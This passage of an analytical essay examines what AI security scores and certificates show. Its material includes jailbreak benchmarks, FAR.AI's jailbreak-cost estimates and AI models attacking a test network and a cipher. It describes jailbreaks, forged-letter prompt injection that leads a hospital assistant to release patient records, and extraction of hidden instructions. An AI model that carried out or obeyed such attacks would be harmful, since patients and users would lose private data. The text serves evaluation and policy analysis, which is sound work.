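2. Write a program that goes through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs. It stops at the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement, and outputs that prompt.
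3. This program needs only about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of code. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n.
4. If the program ever output a prompt, a short program would have produced something that, according to the accepted proof, only a long program can produce. The checker can therefore never accept such a proof, even where the statement is true.

So the truth that the checker cannot verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether a prompt is harmful. Vassilev infers from the theorem that some harmful prompts will get past any guardrails, but the theorem alone does not imply this. It also applies to a filter that blocks every prompt, and that filter would let no harmful prompt through. The inference needs the further premise that a useful system must accept many requests and that no fixed set of rules can cleanly separate the harmful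 ones from the rest. Vassilev gives good reasons to believe this. A question about how people break banks' encryption could come from a historian, a student or a thief. But the premise is a claim about language and usefulness, and the theorem does not prove it.

Real systems also limit the length of a prompt, so the number of possible prompts is finite and a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. Vassilev states a second theorem for this case. In practice, the list would be too large to compile, because no organisation has the resources to test every prompt within the length limit.

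The proof does not show how often attacks succeed or what resources they require. It applies equally to a system that fails on one prompt in a trillion and one that fails on every second prompt, a difference that would matter a great deal to a buyer. With the extra premise, it rules out a certificate that promises resistance to all jailbreaks, but not a score that separates strong defences from weak ones. Vassilev's own goal, as quoted by NIST, is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources", and an assessor can at least estimate that cost.

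### Tests made of known attacks

MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark shows how much a result depends on which attacks the assessor includes. In *AILuminate Security*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) applied publicly known jailbreak tactics to 1,200 harmful requests. All 39 text systems did worse under attack. On average, they gave acceptable answers to 79.9% of the plain requests and 60.1% of the attacks. Thirty-five systems received a lower grade for jailbreak resistance than for safety, six of them by two levels, and the other four received the same grade for both.

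Two of the tactics had a large effect on the scores, and one had almost none. Every tactic except that one lowered at least one system's score by more than 30 percentage points. The benchmark gives every tactic equal weight, so its average can hide one that nearly always works, and an attacker who discovers that tactic will keep using it. Goel and colleagues write that the results "depend critically on the choice of tactics" and that the grades do not assess risk, because an attacker needs to succeed only once.

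The size of the gap is also uncertain. An AI model marked the answers, and on attacked versions of a trial set it wrongly failed 29.7% of the acceptable answers and wrongly passed 17.1% of the unacceptable ones. If it made mistakes at that rate throughout the attack test, a system that gave only acceptable answers would score about 70%. The model must have marked the plain requests more leniently, because the average there was nearly 80%. Some of the 20-point gap could therefore come from harsher marking under attack. Still, every system scored lower under attack, which is good evidence that jailbreaks matter.

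Known attacks are still worth testing because many attackers will start with what they can find online, and a product that resists those attacks is harder to break than one that does not. But a pass shows resistance only to the attacks in the test and others much like them.

### The system around the model

How much damage a language model can do depends on how a hospital uses it. Suppose one hospital's model follows the instructions in one in ten forged referral letters, but it can only draft messages, and a clerk checks each one before sending it. A second hospital's model follows the instructions in only one in a hundred, but the hospital lets it send patient records to any address. The second model would score better in a test of the two models, although the first hospital's patients are probably safer.

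This is the institute's best point, but it is a stronger objection to scores for bare models than to scores in general. An assessor can test the assistant with its real tools, permissions and human checks in place. The result then applies only to that deployment, so other hospitals cannot simply reuse it, and much of the saving from shared testing is lost. There is also no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models and deployments, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report published by the Centre for the Governance of AI.

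### What a failed test shows

The strongest reply to the "no security meter" argument is that a score can show that a system is insecure, even if it cannot show that one is secure. One successful attack proves that a system has a vulnerability, whatever other attacks exist. FAR.AI built its leaderboard around this asymmetry.

In results published in July 2026, FAR.AI estimated what it would cost an attacker to find a "universal jailbreak" for each of four leading models. It defined this as a reusable attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI ran the same attacks on each model, using software that automatically combined known techniques and sent several hundred thousand prompts.

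| Model | Estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

The cost of breaking Grok 4.5 fell to $24 for cyber attacks alone. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that every weakness FAR.AI found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. A low figure therefore shows both that somebody broke the model once and that its developer had not matched protections its competitors already used.

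The $14,000 is a lower limit, and FAR.AI warns that it "is not a certificate of safety". The team tested a sample of attacks and held some back. The costs assume a low-effort attacker using FAR.AI's tools, and for some models an expert could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), sets a minimum standard on the same principle. A model that fails is guaranteed to lack state-of-the-art security, but one that passes may still be insecure.

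A pass still gives some information about a product's security. Suppose 50 of 100 products are well defended, and all 50 pass a test. Of the 50 badly defended products, 25 fail and 25 pass because their weaknesses lie outside the test. A failure then shows that a product is badly defended, and a pass raises the probability that it is well defended from 50% to 67% (50 of 75). If a broader test let only 5 badly defended products through, a pass would raise the probability to 91% (50 of 55). "No meter" is therefore a fair warning against certainty, but it doesn't mean that a pass is uninformative.

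A failed test is also limited evidence. The judge has to be right that the attack succeeded, and the attack has to matter to the buyer. FAR.AI tested whether AI systems would help with weapons and cyber attacks. A poor result is a bad sign about the developer's safeguards, but the hospital cannot learn from it whether a forged letter could extract patient records.

A model's security result depends heavily on the test, and a brochure could accurately quote either of two very different results for GPT-5.6 Sol. The model withstood every attack that FAR.AI ran, but it refused 59% of requests in OpenAI's own set of cyber jailbreaks. On the same set, the newer Astra refused 91.5%. The two tests used different prompts. OpenAI's also seems to concern the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI tested the model together with the filters and monitors around it.

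### What a mathematical guarantee covers

For some AI systems, certified robustness provides stronger evidence than a test. It guarantees that no change to an input within a stated limit can alter the system's answer. This includes attacks that nobody has invented yet, so adaptive attackers do not defeat it. Researchers have developed it mostly for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories.

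One common method, randomised smoothing, can be applied to a model that reads medical scans. The system makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each and takes the most common answer. If p₁ is a cautious low estimate of how often that answer appears and p₂ is a cautious high estimate for the runner-up, the guarantee reaches out to a distance of

r = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

where σ is the amount of noise and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, r is about 0.64. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If an attacker changes 10,000 pixels by 0.005 each, the distance is 0.5, and the guarantee holds. If the attacker turns a single black pixel white, the distance is 1, and the guarantee no longer applies. Because p₁ and p₂ come from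 samples, it also holds only with high probability.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that such guarantees do not yet amount to security. A guarantee is unlikely to cover a slight rotation of the image, which can change many pixels at once. It also does not cover theft of the model or hidden faults planted during training, and it does not show that the answer is right. If an attacker has already altered the scan, the guarantee may apply to a wrong answer, and a model that called every scan healthy would receive a certificate for all of them. An attacker who can see the certificates also learns where to look for weak points. Cullen and colleagues worry most about users who hear "guaranteed" and drop their other defences.

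A small change is hard to define for the hospital's assistant because it works with language. A polite rewording can replace most of the words in a request without changing its meaning. An assessor who offers such a guarantee should state which changes it covers, in terms the buyer can check.

### How quickly results age

In December, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a test in which the attacker was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had withstood FAR.AI's attacks in July. The institute measured whether AI models could take over a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network had stronger protections than an earlier one and no deliberately planted way in, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

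GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded at the UK institute's hardest cybersecurity test. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing. Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the institute had expected the test to last "for a lot longer". As recently as April, the first model to complete the institute's easier network succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts.

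These results measure the models' skill as attackers, not how secure the models are, but they also imply that a target's security score can depend on the attacker. If the institute had graded the network by how often AI attackers failed, the same unchanged network would have received a perfect score with GPT-5.6 Sol as the attacker and a zero with GPT-6 Astra.

The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. But the jump in ability also appears in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities. It reports that average success on one set of attack scenarios rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model solved any of the hardest challenges in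 a separate set involving real software and hardware.

Safeguards on commercial models may keep many attackers from using these abilities for a while. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, offer less of this protection. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind the leading models on cyber tasks, and the AI Security Institute has since measured a smaller gap. The institute cautions that this gap does not predict whether open models will match the leading models' latest jumps. Even so, a result from testing only against attackers' current tools may not hold for a year.

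Confidence based on long expert review can also end suddenly. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a method of proving who sent a message, and was designed to resist quantum computers. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. The researcher working with the model was not an expert in this type of cryptography.

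The attack exploits a symmetry in HAWK's underlying mathematics. Earlier work had shown that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but nobody had established whether an attacker could feasibly find one. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack cut the estimated work needed to recover a secret key from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody was using HAWK to protect real messages. The weakness existed throughout the two years of review. The reviewers accurately reported what they had found, but their results were weaker evidence of security than they appeared.

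HAWK is not an AI system, and cryptographic schemes were failing late in their evaluation before AI was used to attack them. Researchers had already broken SIKE, a candidate in a related US competition, in an hour on a laptop. Some designs also stay secure for longer than others. In the same project, Anthropic reported an attack 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best on a reduced form of AES, a widely used encryption standard from 2001. The attack worked on 7 of the cipher's 10 rounds and remained completely impractical, so the full cipher is still unbroken. A design with a large safety margin can withstand a better attack that would defeat a system that barely passed its test.

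Old results can also understate a system's security. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, write that AI companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it. A model that failed in July may therefore resist the same attack in August. Vendors also update their products for other reasons, and such an update could weaken a defence. Making every score expire after a set time would account for some of these changes, but not for an update the day after the test.

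### What a dated score entitles a reader to believe

A passing score shows that, on the test date, a particular version and configuration of the system resisted a stated share of a stated set of attacks, carried out with a stated level of skill and budget. This result is subject to error in the tests and the marking. How well it still applies depends on how much the system, its surroundings and the available attacks have changed since then.

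FAR.AI's result for Claude Fable 5 means that an attacker relying on FAR.AI's tools in late July 2026 would probably have needed to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for the tested kinds of harmful request. A hospital that reads this in December can treat it as evidence that the developer had built strong safeguards by July. The hospital can't conclude from it that an assistant built on the model will protect patient records, or that an attacker with newer tools would need to spend as much.

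If the marking is sound, a reader can conclude from a failing score that the system was vulnerable to the tested attack on the date of the test. A buyer can reasonably assume that it remains vulnerable until the vendor shows that the same attack no longer works.

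## Over-reliance: trusting a score beyond what it shows

People over-rely on a score when they trust it more than the evidence behind it justifies, and this matters most when it changes what they do. Suppose a passing grade raises the chance that the hospital's assistant is well defended from 50% to 67%, as in the earlier example of 100 products. A clerk who checks every outgoing message costs $60,000 a year and would stop any theft of patient records. Without the clerk, a badly defended assistant has a 30% chance each year of a theft that costs $1 million, and a well-defended one has a 1% chance. The expected loss is then about $107,000 a year (a third of $300,000 plus two thirds of $10,000), which is more than the clerk costs. A committee that reads the grade as a 95% chance of good defences would estimate the loss at $24,500 and cut the clerk's job.

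Under-reliance is a mistake too. A committee that ignores the grade altogether throws away real information and may buy the worse product.

### Four uses of the same B

Suppose the B in the brochure comes from a test in June, when an assessor tried published jailbreaks on the vendor's standard version. The doctor on the committee reasonably takes the B as a reason to prefer this assistant to a rival that got a C in the same test, but still wants to know about data theft. The finance officer over-relies on the B by concluding that patient records are safe and proposing to cut the clerk.

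Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system suggests even when you have evidence against it. Suppose the hospital's purchasing software reads the B and marks the vendor "approved". An IT manager has an email from another hospital describing how someone used a forged letter to get records out of the same assistant, but clicks "confirm" anyway. The manager has deferred to the software and may have no opinion about the B.

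The hospital's lawyer thinks the B rating is close to worthless but files the certificate carefully, because after a breach the hospital can use it to show that it bought a rated product. The hospital is using the certificate to protect itself from blame, and nobody has misread the score.

A better explanation of the B might correct the finance officer's misreading, but it would not change the lawyer's behaviour, which makes sense as long as courts, insurers or the hospital's board accept a certificate as an excuse. The two cases are hard to tell apart from outside because in both the hospital ends up with a rated product and few other checks. Most experiments on labels measure trust, so they provide some evidence about people like the finance officer but very little about people like the lawyer.

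### Experiments on labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use, such as route planning. They rated their trust in each from 0 to 100, learned about a certification label, then rated the same AI again as if it had the label. Average trust rose from 49.4 to 58.5 for high-stakes uses and from 66.7 to 73.3 for low-stakes ones. Willingness to use the AI rose by 8.4 and 4.6 points respectively. These effects are small to medium (Hedges' g between 0.27 and 0.51). The study had no control group, so some of the rise may come from participants guessing what the researchers hoped to see.

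A label backed by a proper audit ought to raise trust, but the rise becomes over-reliance when it goes beyond what the auditors checked. This survey used the Swiss Digital Trust Label, which was not designed for AI. Its 35 criteria cover matters such as encryption, data handling and continuity of service. In separate interviews with 12 people, some pointed out that the label didn't cover how often the AI is right, and a few worried about "blind trust". In the survey, 71% said they would be more likely to accept a decision from a labelled AI, but only 55% agreed that the label addressed their concerns. So at least 15% would be more likely to accept the AI's decisions without agreeing that the label addressed their concerns.

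In Pfeuffer (2026), *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, 100 German speakers rated imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some of which carried a traffic-light label. Trust, acceptance and intention to use all rose from red to yellow to green, and participants were willing to pay more for a better colour. Pfeuffer told them that the colours reflected seven European criteria for trustworthy AI, but deliberately set no thresholds and gave no rule for combining the criteria, so they had no way of knowing what separated green from yellow.

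In Pfeuffer's experiment, the people who rated their own AI literacy highest reacted more strongly to the colours, trusting green products more and red ones less. Pfeuffer treats this result cautiously because some ratings were already near the bottom of the scale. It still gives some reason to doubt that general training in AI would keep a purchasing committee from relying too much on a score.

In the same experiment, people trusted products without a label about as much as those with a yellow one. This is a problem for voluntary labelling, because a vendor with a bad product would do better to have no label than a red one. *Beyond Black Boxes* (De Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) tested a label that a product either has or lacks, and found that seeing a labelled system made people trust unlabelled ones less. The two results may be compatible, since a missing label could seem acceptable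 when some labels are bad grades but look like a failure when the only label is a good one.

*In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally did not change trust in an AI system, although trust did rise among people who trusted the institution behind the seal. The same security score might therefore have little effect on trust if it comes from an unknown company, but a large effect if it comes from a respected standards body.

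Trust ratings are also an indirect measure of over-reliance, because someone can trust a product more and still check its work. OwnYourAI, an AI vendor, summarises a 2026 experiment with 644 participants that measured trust and also vigilance, which is closer to whether people check. Certification raised trust before use from 3.19 to 3.53 and lowered vigilance from 3.87 to 3.67. The drop in vigilance was small, and both effects faded once people had used the system.

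That fading is reassuring for accuracy, but I doubt it would happen with security. A doctor who uses the assistant every day will notice bad summaries, but won't notice that it would hand records to an attacker, because it works normally until the attack. Months of ordinary use would therefore not correct the committee's first impression, and might strengthen it.

Older work on connected devices is more encouraging. In *The Impact of IoT Security Labelling on Consumer Product Choice and Willingness to Pay*, from 2020, Johnson, Blythe and colleagues had people choose between products that differed in price, functions and security label. People were more likely to choose a product with a label, unless the label implied weak security. For two of the labels, they would pay as much for security as for premium functions. Participants' written answers showed no sign that the labels created a false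 sense of security, but this is weak evidence because people with a false sense of security are not usually aware of it.

### Narrow and general certificates

None of these experiments directly tested whether readers can tell a certificate for one property from a certificate for everything. Pfeuffer's work comes closest, because an earlier study had used the same traffic light for data security and privacy alone. Trust rose with the colours in both studies, although the light covered one property in the earlier study and seven in the later one. But the participants were different and the products looked different, so the effect sizes cannot be compared safely. To settle the question, researchers would have to show a narrow label and a general one to comparable groups, then ask about a risk that only the general one covers.

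Interviews by Scharowski and colleagues suggest that whether people understand a label as intended depends on the word it uses. The label's definition of security matched what 11 of the 12 people already had in mind, but its definition of "fair user interaction" did so for only 2. People who share the label's idea of security could still misread a security score, because the label's criteria concern things like encrypting data in transit. If they see a good grade on a jailbreak benchmark, they will probably think that the vendor has protected the data, which the benchmark does not test.

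Lay readers may also misjudge how long a certificate stays reliable. OwnYourAI's *Certified AI System = Trustworthy?* summarises interviews with 15 AI experts and 15 lay users. The lay users viewed certification more positively than the experts did and preferred annual checks, which can miss faults that updates introduce between checks. The experts wanted monitoring tied to updates.

Adding information to the label might reduce over-reliance, but it could also increase it. Fischer, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Communication Gap*, found in interviews that AI labels involve a trade-off between simplicity and complexity. De Almeida and colleagues found that a label listing the principles of trustworthy AI raised intention to use more than a plain one did. A label that states the assessment's limits, such as "tested for jailbreaks only, June 2026", might instead lower intention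 to use, and that wording would be inexpensive to test.

### What professionals do with scores

Professionals, as well as consumers, can over-rely on scores. The best evidence about professionals concerns CVSS, the severity score behind OWASP's AIVSS. CVSS measures how bad a flaw is, not how likely anyone is to exploit it, but US government guidance told organisations to use the score to help decide which flaws to fix first.

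Allodi and Massacci (2013), in *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?*, tested that rule by comparing 49,599 flaws in the US national database with 1,277 that the security company Symantec had seen in real attacks. High scores did carry some information, since roughly 9% of flaws scoring 9 or more turned up in attacks, against a little over 1% of those scoring below 6. But a team that patched everything scoring 6 or more would have fixed about 28 flaws for each one that attackers were using, and would still have missed 21% of the ones in use.

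Old or obscure software could distort a raw comparison like this, because Symantec might never see attacks on it. Allodi and Massacci therefore drew random samples of flaws similar to the exploited ones. In the journal version, *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014), they liken the method to the one researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Patching by the score alone reduced risk by about 3%. Adding information about whether an exploit existed, or was for sale on the black market, raised the reduction to as much as 60%.

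The study tests a rule without observing what patching teams did. Symantec's data also leave out attacks that a skilled person aims at one company. Within those limits, the study shows how a reasonable measure of one thing becomes a poor guide to another. AIVSS has part of the same problem, because it rates a flaw with a published demonstration only about 3% lower than one that attackers are already using. In Allodi and Massacci's data, only about 4% of flaws that had a public demonstration but were not in the criminals' exploit kits turned up in real attacks.

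Professionals can also rely on documents that were not written about security. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examines three AI governance frameworks: the US AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the UK data protection regulator's AI toolkit, and the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers reviewed them line by line, and four industry experts checked the results. They found 136 security concerns, meaning advice that could weaken security if an organisation followed it as written. By their count, the NIST framework left 69% of the identified risks unaddressed, and the UK toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved.

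The study criticises many organisations for treating compliance with the frameworks as protection against attackers. It takes this claim from earlier literature and does not measure it. It does not argue that the frameworks fail at their own purposes, which include protecting rights and promoting trustworthy AI. The percentages rest on the researchers' own judgements of what counts as a concern. The researchers agreed closely with one another, but the study does not show that organisations using these frameworks suffer more attacks.

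Once a score enters a compliance system, one person's misreading can spread. Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues (2026), in *The Amplifier Effect*, describe software that copies a single answer, with its supporting document, to every related question in other legal and technical frameworks. They estimate the number of resulting claims as

A ≈ 1 + k × (F − 1)

where F is the number of frameworks and k is the average number of related questions in each of the others. With four frameworks and k = 3, one answer becomes ten claims. In their example, an employee attaches a vulnerability scan that covered only one of a product's three components, and four compliance claims inherit the mistake. If the hospital's compliance officer attached the B as proof of "adequate AI security", the same thing could happen. This is an analysis of how the software works, and Kekatos and colleagues did not measure how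 often users make such mistakes.

### The Target breach

In September 2013, the US retailer Target received certification that it met the payment-card industry's security standard. In November, attackers put malicious software on its tills and began collecting card numbers, eventually taking about 40 million. They had got in with login details stolen from a heating and refrigeration contractor. A March 2014 staff report for the US Senate's Commerce Committee found that Target appeared to have missed several automatic warnings from its security software.

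The Target case shows that a company can satisfy an assessor and lose tens of millions of card numbers within about three months. It does not show that certification breeds complacency, as people often claim, because the public record does not establish that Target's staff ignored the warnings because of the certificate. They may have been overworked, or used to false alarms. We also can't judge from this case whether certified retailers suffer more or fewer breaches than others, because certified retailers that avoid breaches don't make the news.

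After the breach, Target's chief executive defended the company by pointing out that it had held the certification since September. The lawyer on the hospital's committee hopes to use the B in the same way. The card industry already had its own defence: in 2009 a Visa executive had said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant at the time of the breach. That may be true, since a company can stop following the rules the day after the assessor leaves. But if every breach is taken as proof that compliance had lapsed, no breach can be evidence against the standard, and buyers cannot learn from experience how far to trust the certificate.

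### The ethical argument

Suppose the B was accurate, the committee read too much into it, and patients lost their privacy. The argument that the issuer shares the responsibility goes like this:

1. By publishing a single score for buyers, the issuer invites people to rely on it.
2. The issuer can foresee that many of them will read more into it than the tests support.
3. Some of the people whom this harms, such as patients, never chose to rely on the score.
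4. Anyone who invites reliance, and can foresee that misreading will harm people who did not choose the risk, should take reasonable steps to prevent it.
5. An issuer that does not take those steps is therefore partly responsible for the harm, even if its score was accurate.

Only some scores encourage buyers to rely on them. AILuminate's top-level grade, which is meant for nontechnical buyers, clearly does. OWASP's score for single flaws is meant for security teams, and a vendor that put it in a brochure would be misusing it.

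The experiments moderately support the second premise. Labels usually raise trust, people respond to colours with no stated thresholds, and certification can slightly lower vigilance. Cullen and colleagues worry about dropped defences partly because the word "certification" implies an absolute improvement in security, and they suggest that the result may be more "security theater" than security. They argue from how people are likely to read the word and have no data on deployers, but a reasonable expectation of misreading still gives an issuer a reason to act.

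Probably nobody would dispute the third premise in the hospital's case. When the committee bought the assistant, it accepted some risk on behalf of patients who had never heard of the B score.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth. A critic could say that adults are responsible for reading what they sign, and that an issuer who states the limits of a test has done enough. Several issuers do this, including MLCommons and FAR.AI, which both warn against reading too much into their results. But a warning only helps if the person relying on the score sees it, and a vendor can easily copy a grade from a technical report into a brochure without the warning. On my reading, an issuer that knows this and licenses the bare grade for advertising has not taken reasonable steps, while one that forbids vendors to show the grade without its date and scope probably has.

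If all the premises are true, issuers owe something to people beyond their customers, but it does not follow that issuers should stop publishing scores.

### How the blame divides

Responsibility should depend on what each party knew and could have changed. Suppose that in each of three versions of the story, the assistant releases patient records in response to a forged referral letter.

In one version, the vendor knew about the weakness and kept showing the B. The vendor bears most of the blame, because neither the assessor nor the hospital could easily have found out. In another, the assessor claimed to have tested for data theft but made only ten attempts, and the vendor and the hospital believed the claim in good faith. In the last, after the test, the hospital gave the assistant permission to write to any address, so the B was for a different system from the one in use. Singh (2026),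 in *Certified Compliant, Demonstrably Vulnerable*, imagines a case where blame is harder to divide because everyone followed a procedure that turned out to be inadequate. A vendor supplies its certificates, the security team runs some test prompts and is satisfied, and weeks later an employee gets the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions in casual conversation.

The shares of blame also need not add up to 100%. If the vendor hid a flaw and the hospital cut the clerk's job, either could have prevented the theft on its own, and neither is less at fault because the other also failed. Treating blame as a fixed quantity encourages each party to blame the others. After the Target breach, two banks sued both the retailer and Trustwave, a security company that they said had assessed it, but soon withdrew the claims. Trustwave's chief executive said that Target had not outsourced its data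 security to the company. That is a fair point about who runs a network, but it doesn't establish whether any assessment by Trustwave was sound.

A hospital chain with its own security team has less excuse for misreading a B score than a rural clinic with one part-time technician. The assessor has to do more to prevent misreading when a score's intended readers can check less for themselves. The clinic still has duties that require no expertise, such as not letting its AI assistant send records to strangers.

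### If there were no score

The main counterargument is that buyers have to rely on something. Without a score, the committee would go by brand, price and the quality of the sales presentation, and people can over-rely on those too. A brand is some evidence, since a large company has a reputation to lose and can afford a security team. But the four models on FAR.AI's leaderboard all come from well-known companies, so buyers could not have learned from the brands that the estimated cost of breaking the models ranged from $58 to more than $14,000.

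Experimental evidence also supports the reply. In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026), people did tasks such as spotting fake hotel reviews. They could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems, some of which were bad. A system's quality depended on its accuracy and the quality of its data. Some participants saw neither, some saw only the accuracy score, and some saw both.

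People with no information used AI too little when bad systems were rare and too much when they were common. The accuracy score alone helped people avoid bad systems, and the benefit was large enough to offset a doubling in the number of bad systems. This benefit shrank when bad systems dominated the market. In the market with the most bad systems, people who saw both scores avoided bad systems but were still too cautious with good ones. They handed only about 58% of decisions to systems that were right 90% of the time, and lost about 20% compared with delegating every decision.

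How far this applies to security is uncertain. The experiment measured accuracy, which, unlike security, does not change when an opponent looks for weaknesses. It also did not compare the score with brand or price, and participants had no precautions they could drop in response to the score.

Precautions are where the reply can fail. In the example of the clerk, the hospital's expected yearly costs are as follows.

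| | Keeps the clerk | Cuts the clerk |
|---|---|---|
| No score (50% chance of good defences) | $60,000 | $155,000 |
| Product with a passing grade (67% chance) | $60,000 | about $107,000 |

If the hospital would never have employed a clerk, the score saves it about $48,000 a year, even if the committee badly misreads the grade. If it would have kept the clerk without a score but cuts the post because of one, it is about $47,000 a year worse off, even though its product is more likely to be secure. The reply is therefore right about buyers who would otherwise take no precautions, but may be wrong about careful ones. I know of no study that shows how many real buyers are in each group.

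To find out, researchers could give professional software buyers a set of AI products whose weaknesses the researchers already know, including some that the score's tests don't cover. They would randomly assign each buyer to see either brand and price alone, or brand and price with a single score, a profile, or a score with its scope and date beside it. The buyers would choose a product and decide which safeguards to pay for, and the researchers would then attack the resulting systems and count the losses. If buyers with the bare score lost less than those with only brand and price, the reply would hold despite any misreading. If they chose better products but lost more because they had cut their safeguards, the harm from over-reliance would outweigh the score's benefit.

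## What happens when a score becomes a compliance target

A buyer who relies too heavily on a score misjudges one product. When many buyers, insurers or regulators require the same grade, vendors have a strong reason to reach it and will change their products, or at least what the assessor sees of them. Whether this makes AI systems more secure depends on how closely grades still reflect security when vendors are trying to raise them.

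### From a buyer's threshold to a legal rule

The hospital's committee could start this process unintentionally. Suppose it has treated the B as one consideration among several, and now writes "B or better" into its call for bids. If a B starts at 80 points, a vendor at 79 can win the contract by gaining one more point, while a vendor at 80 gains nothing from another five. Every vendor used to have some reason to improve, but now vendors just below 80 have a very strong reason and those already there have almost no reason.

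Companies' security ratings have already become compliance targets. BitSight rates companies using signs visible from outside their networks. Its chief executive, Stephen Boyer, says in Dark Reading's undated article *Security & Trust Ratings Proliferate* that many customers "will not engage with a vendor below a certain threshold". He adds that a score could determine a company's cyber-insurance premium. Some critics say that companies spend their time on the half of their security problems that BitSight can see, when the other half may be more critical. Boyer calls this "a very fair criticism".

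An insurance condition can put more pressure on a vendor than a buyer's threshold because it still applies after the sale. If the hospital's policy covers data theft only while the assistant holds a B, the hospital loses that cover as soon as the grade drops to C. The vendor would then hear from every customer with a similar policy at once.

The payment-card industry already uses a security score as a pass mark. Many merchants that take cards online must have an approved company scan their systems at least every three months. With some exceptions, any flaw with a CVSS score of 4.0 or more fails the scan, and the merchant has to fix it and scan again. Allodi and Massacci found that severity is a poor guide to which flaws attackers use, so a pass mark of 4.0 catches many that nobody exploits. But it also forces careless merchants to fix flaws they would otherwise leave for years, so the rule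 may still do more good than harm.

The EU's AI Act gives legal force to a cybersecurity certificate. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including defences against poisoned training data and manipulated inputs. Under the current text, in the European Commission's *Article 42*, the law presumes that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements if it has a certificate or "statement of conformity" under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme, but only "in so far as" the document covers those requirements. The vendor then doesn't have to prove compliance separately, and an authority that doubts it has to show that the system falls short. A statement of conformity is weaker evidence than a certificate, because vendors issue it themselves where a scheme allows self-assessment.

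A certificate that covers access controls but not poisoned data creates no presumption about poisoned data. Under Recital 122 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the presumption does not extend to the accuracy and robustness requirements. None of the AI scores now on the market comes from an EU scheme, so a B from RiskRubric has no effect under Article 42. The law attaches the presumption to a certificate, but a future scheme could use a score to decide who gets one.

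An amending law, published on 24 July 2026 and in force since 27 July according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, added a second shortcut for high-risk systems that also fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for software and connected devices. If these systems meet the conditions in Article 12(1) of that act, they automatically count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. One condition is that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection the AI Act demands, which limits the exemption. Under the Cyber Resilience Act itself, an EU certificate at the level "substantial" or higher removes the duty to get a third-party assessment of the same requirements, according to the copy of the law on Springlex (2024). A single certificate can therefore reduce a vendor's duties under two laws, and a gap in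 what the assessor checked could go unnoticed under both.

The presumption in Article 42 already applies, but the requirement behind it, in Article 15, does not yet. *Article 113* delays the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 15, while Article 42 is in the fifth. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the high-risk rules start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Vendors can therefore plan to use the presumption at least a year before they have to comply with the requirement.

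Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, goes further and proposes turning a score into a licence to operate. An assessor would rate each deployment from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment, externality (effects on third parties), control and auditability. The system could run only if its lowest result met a threshold for that country and use, and in safety-critical settings the lower end of each confidence interval would have to meet it too. The licence would be a digital certificate that insurers and regulators could check automatically and the issuer could revoke after an incident. Using the lowest result prevents strong scores from hiding a weak one, as they can in an average. Saparning also argues that mandatory evidence, such as logs and test reports, would prevent gaming. That seems optimistic, because a vendor that could lose its whole market over one number would have a strong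 incentive to tailor its logs and reports to the assessor.

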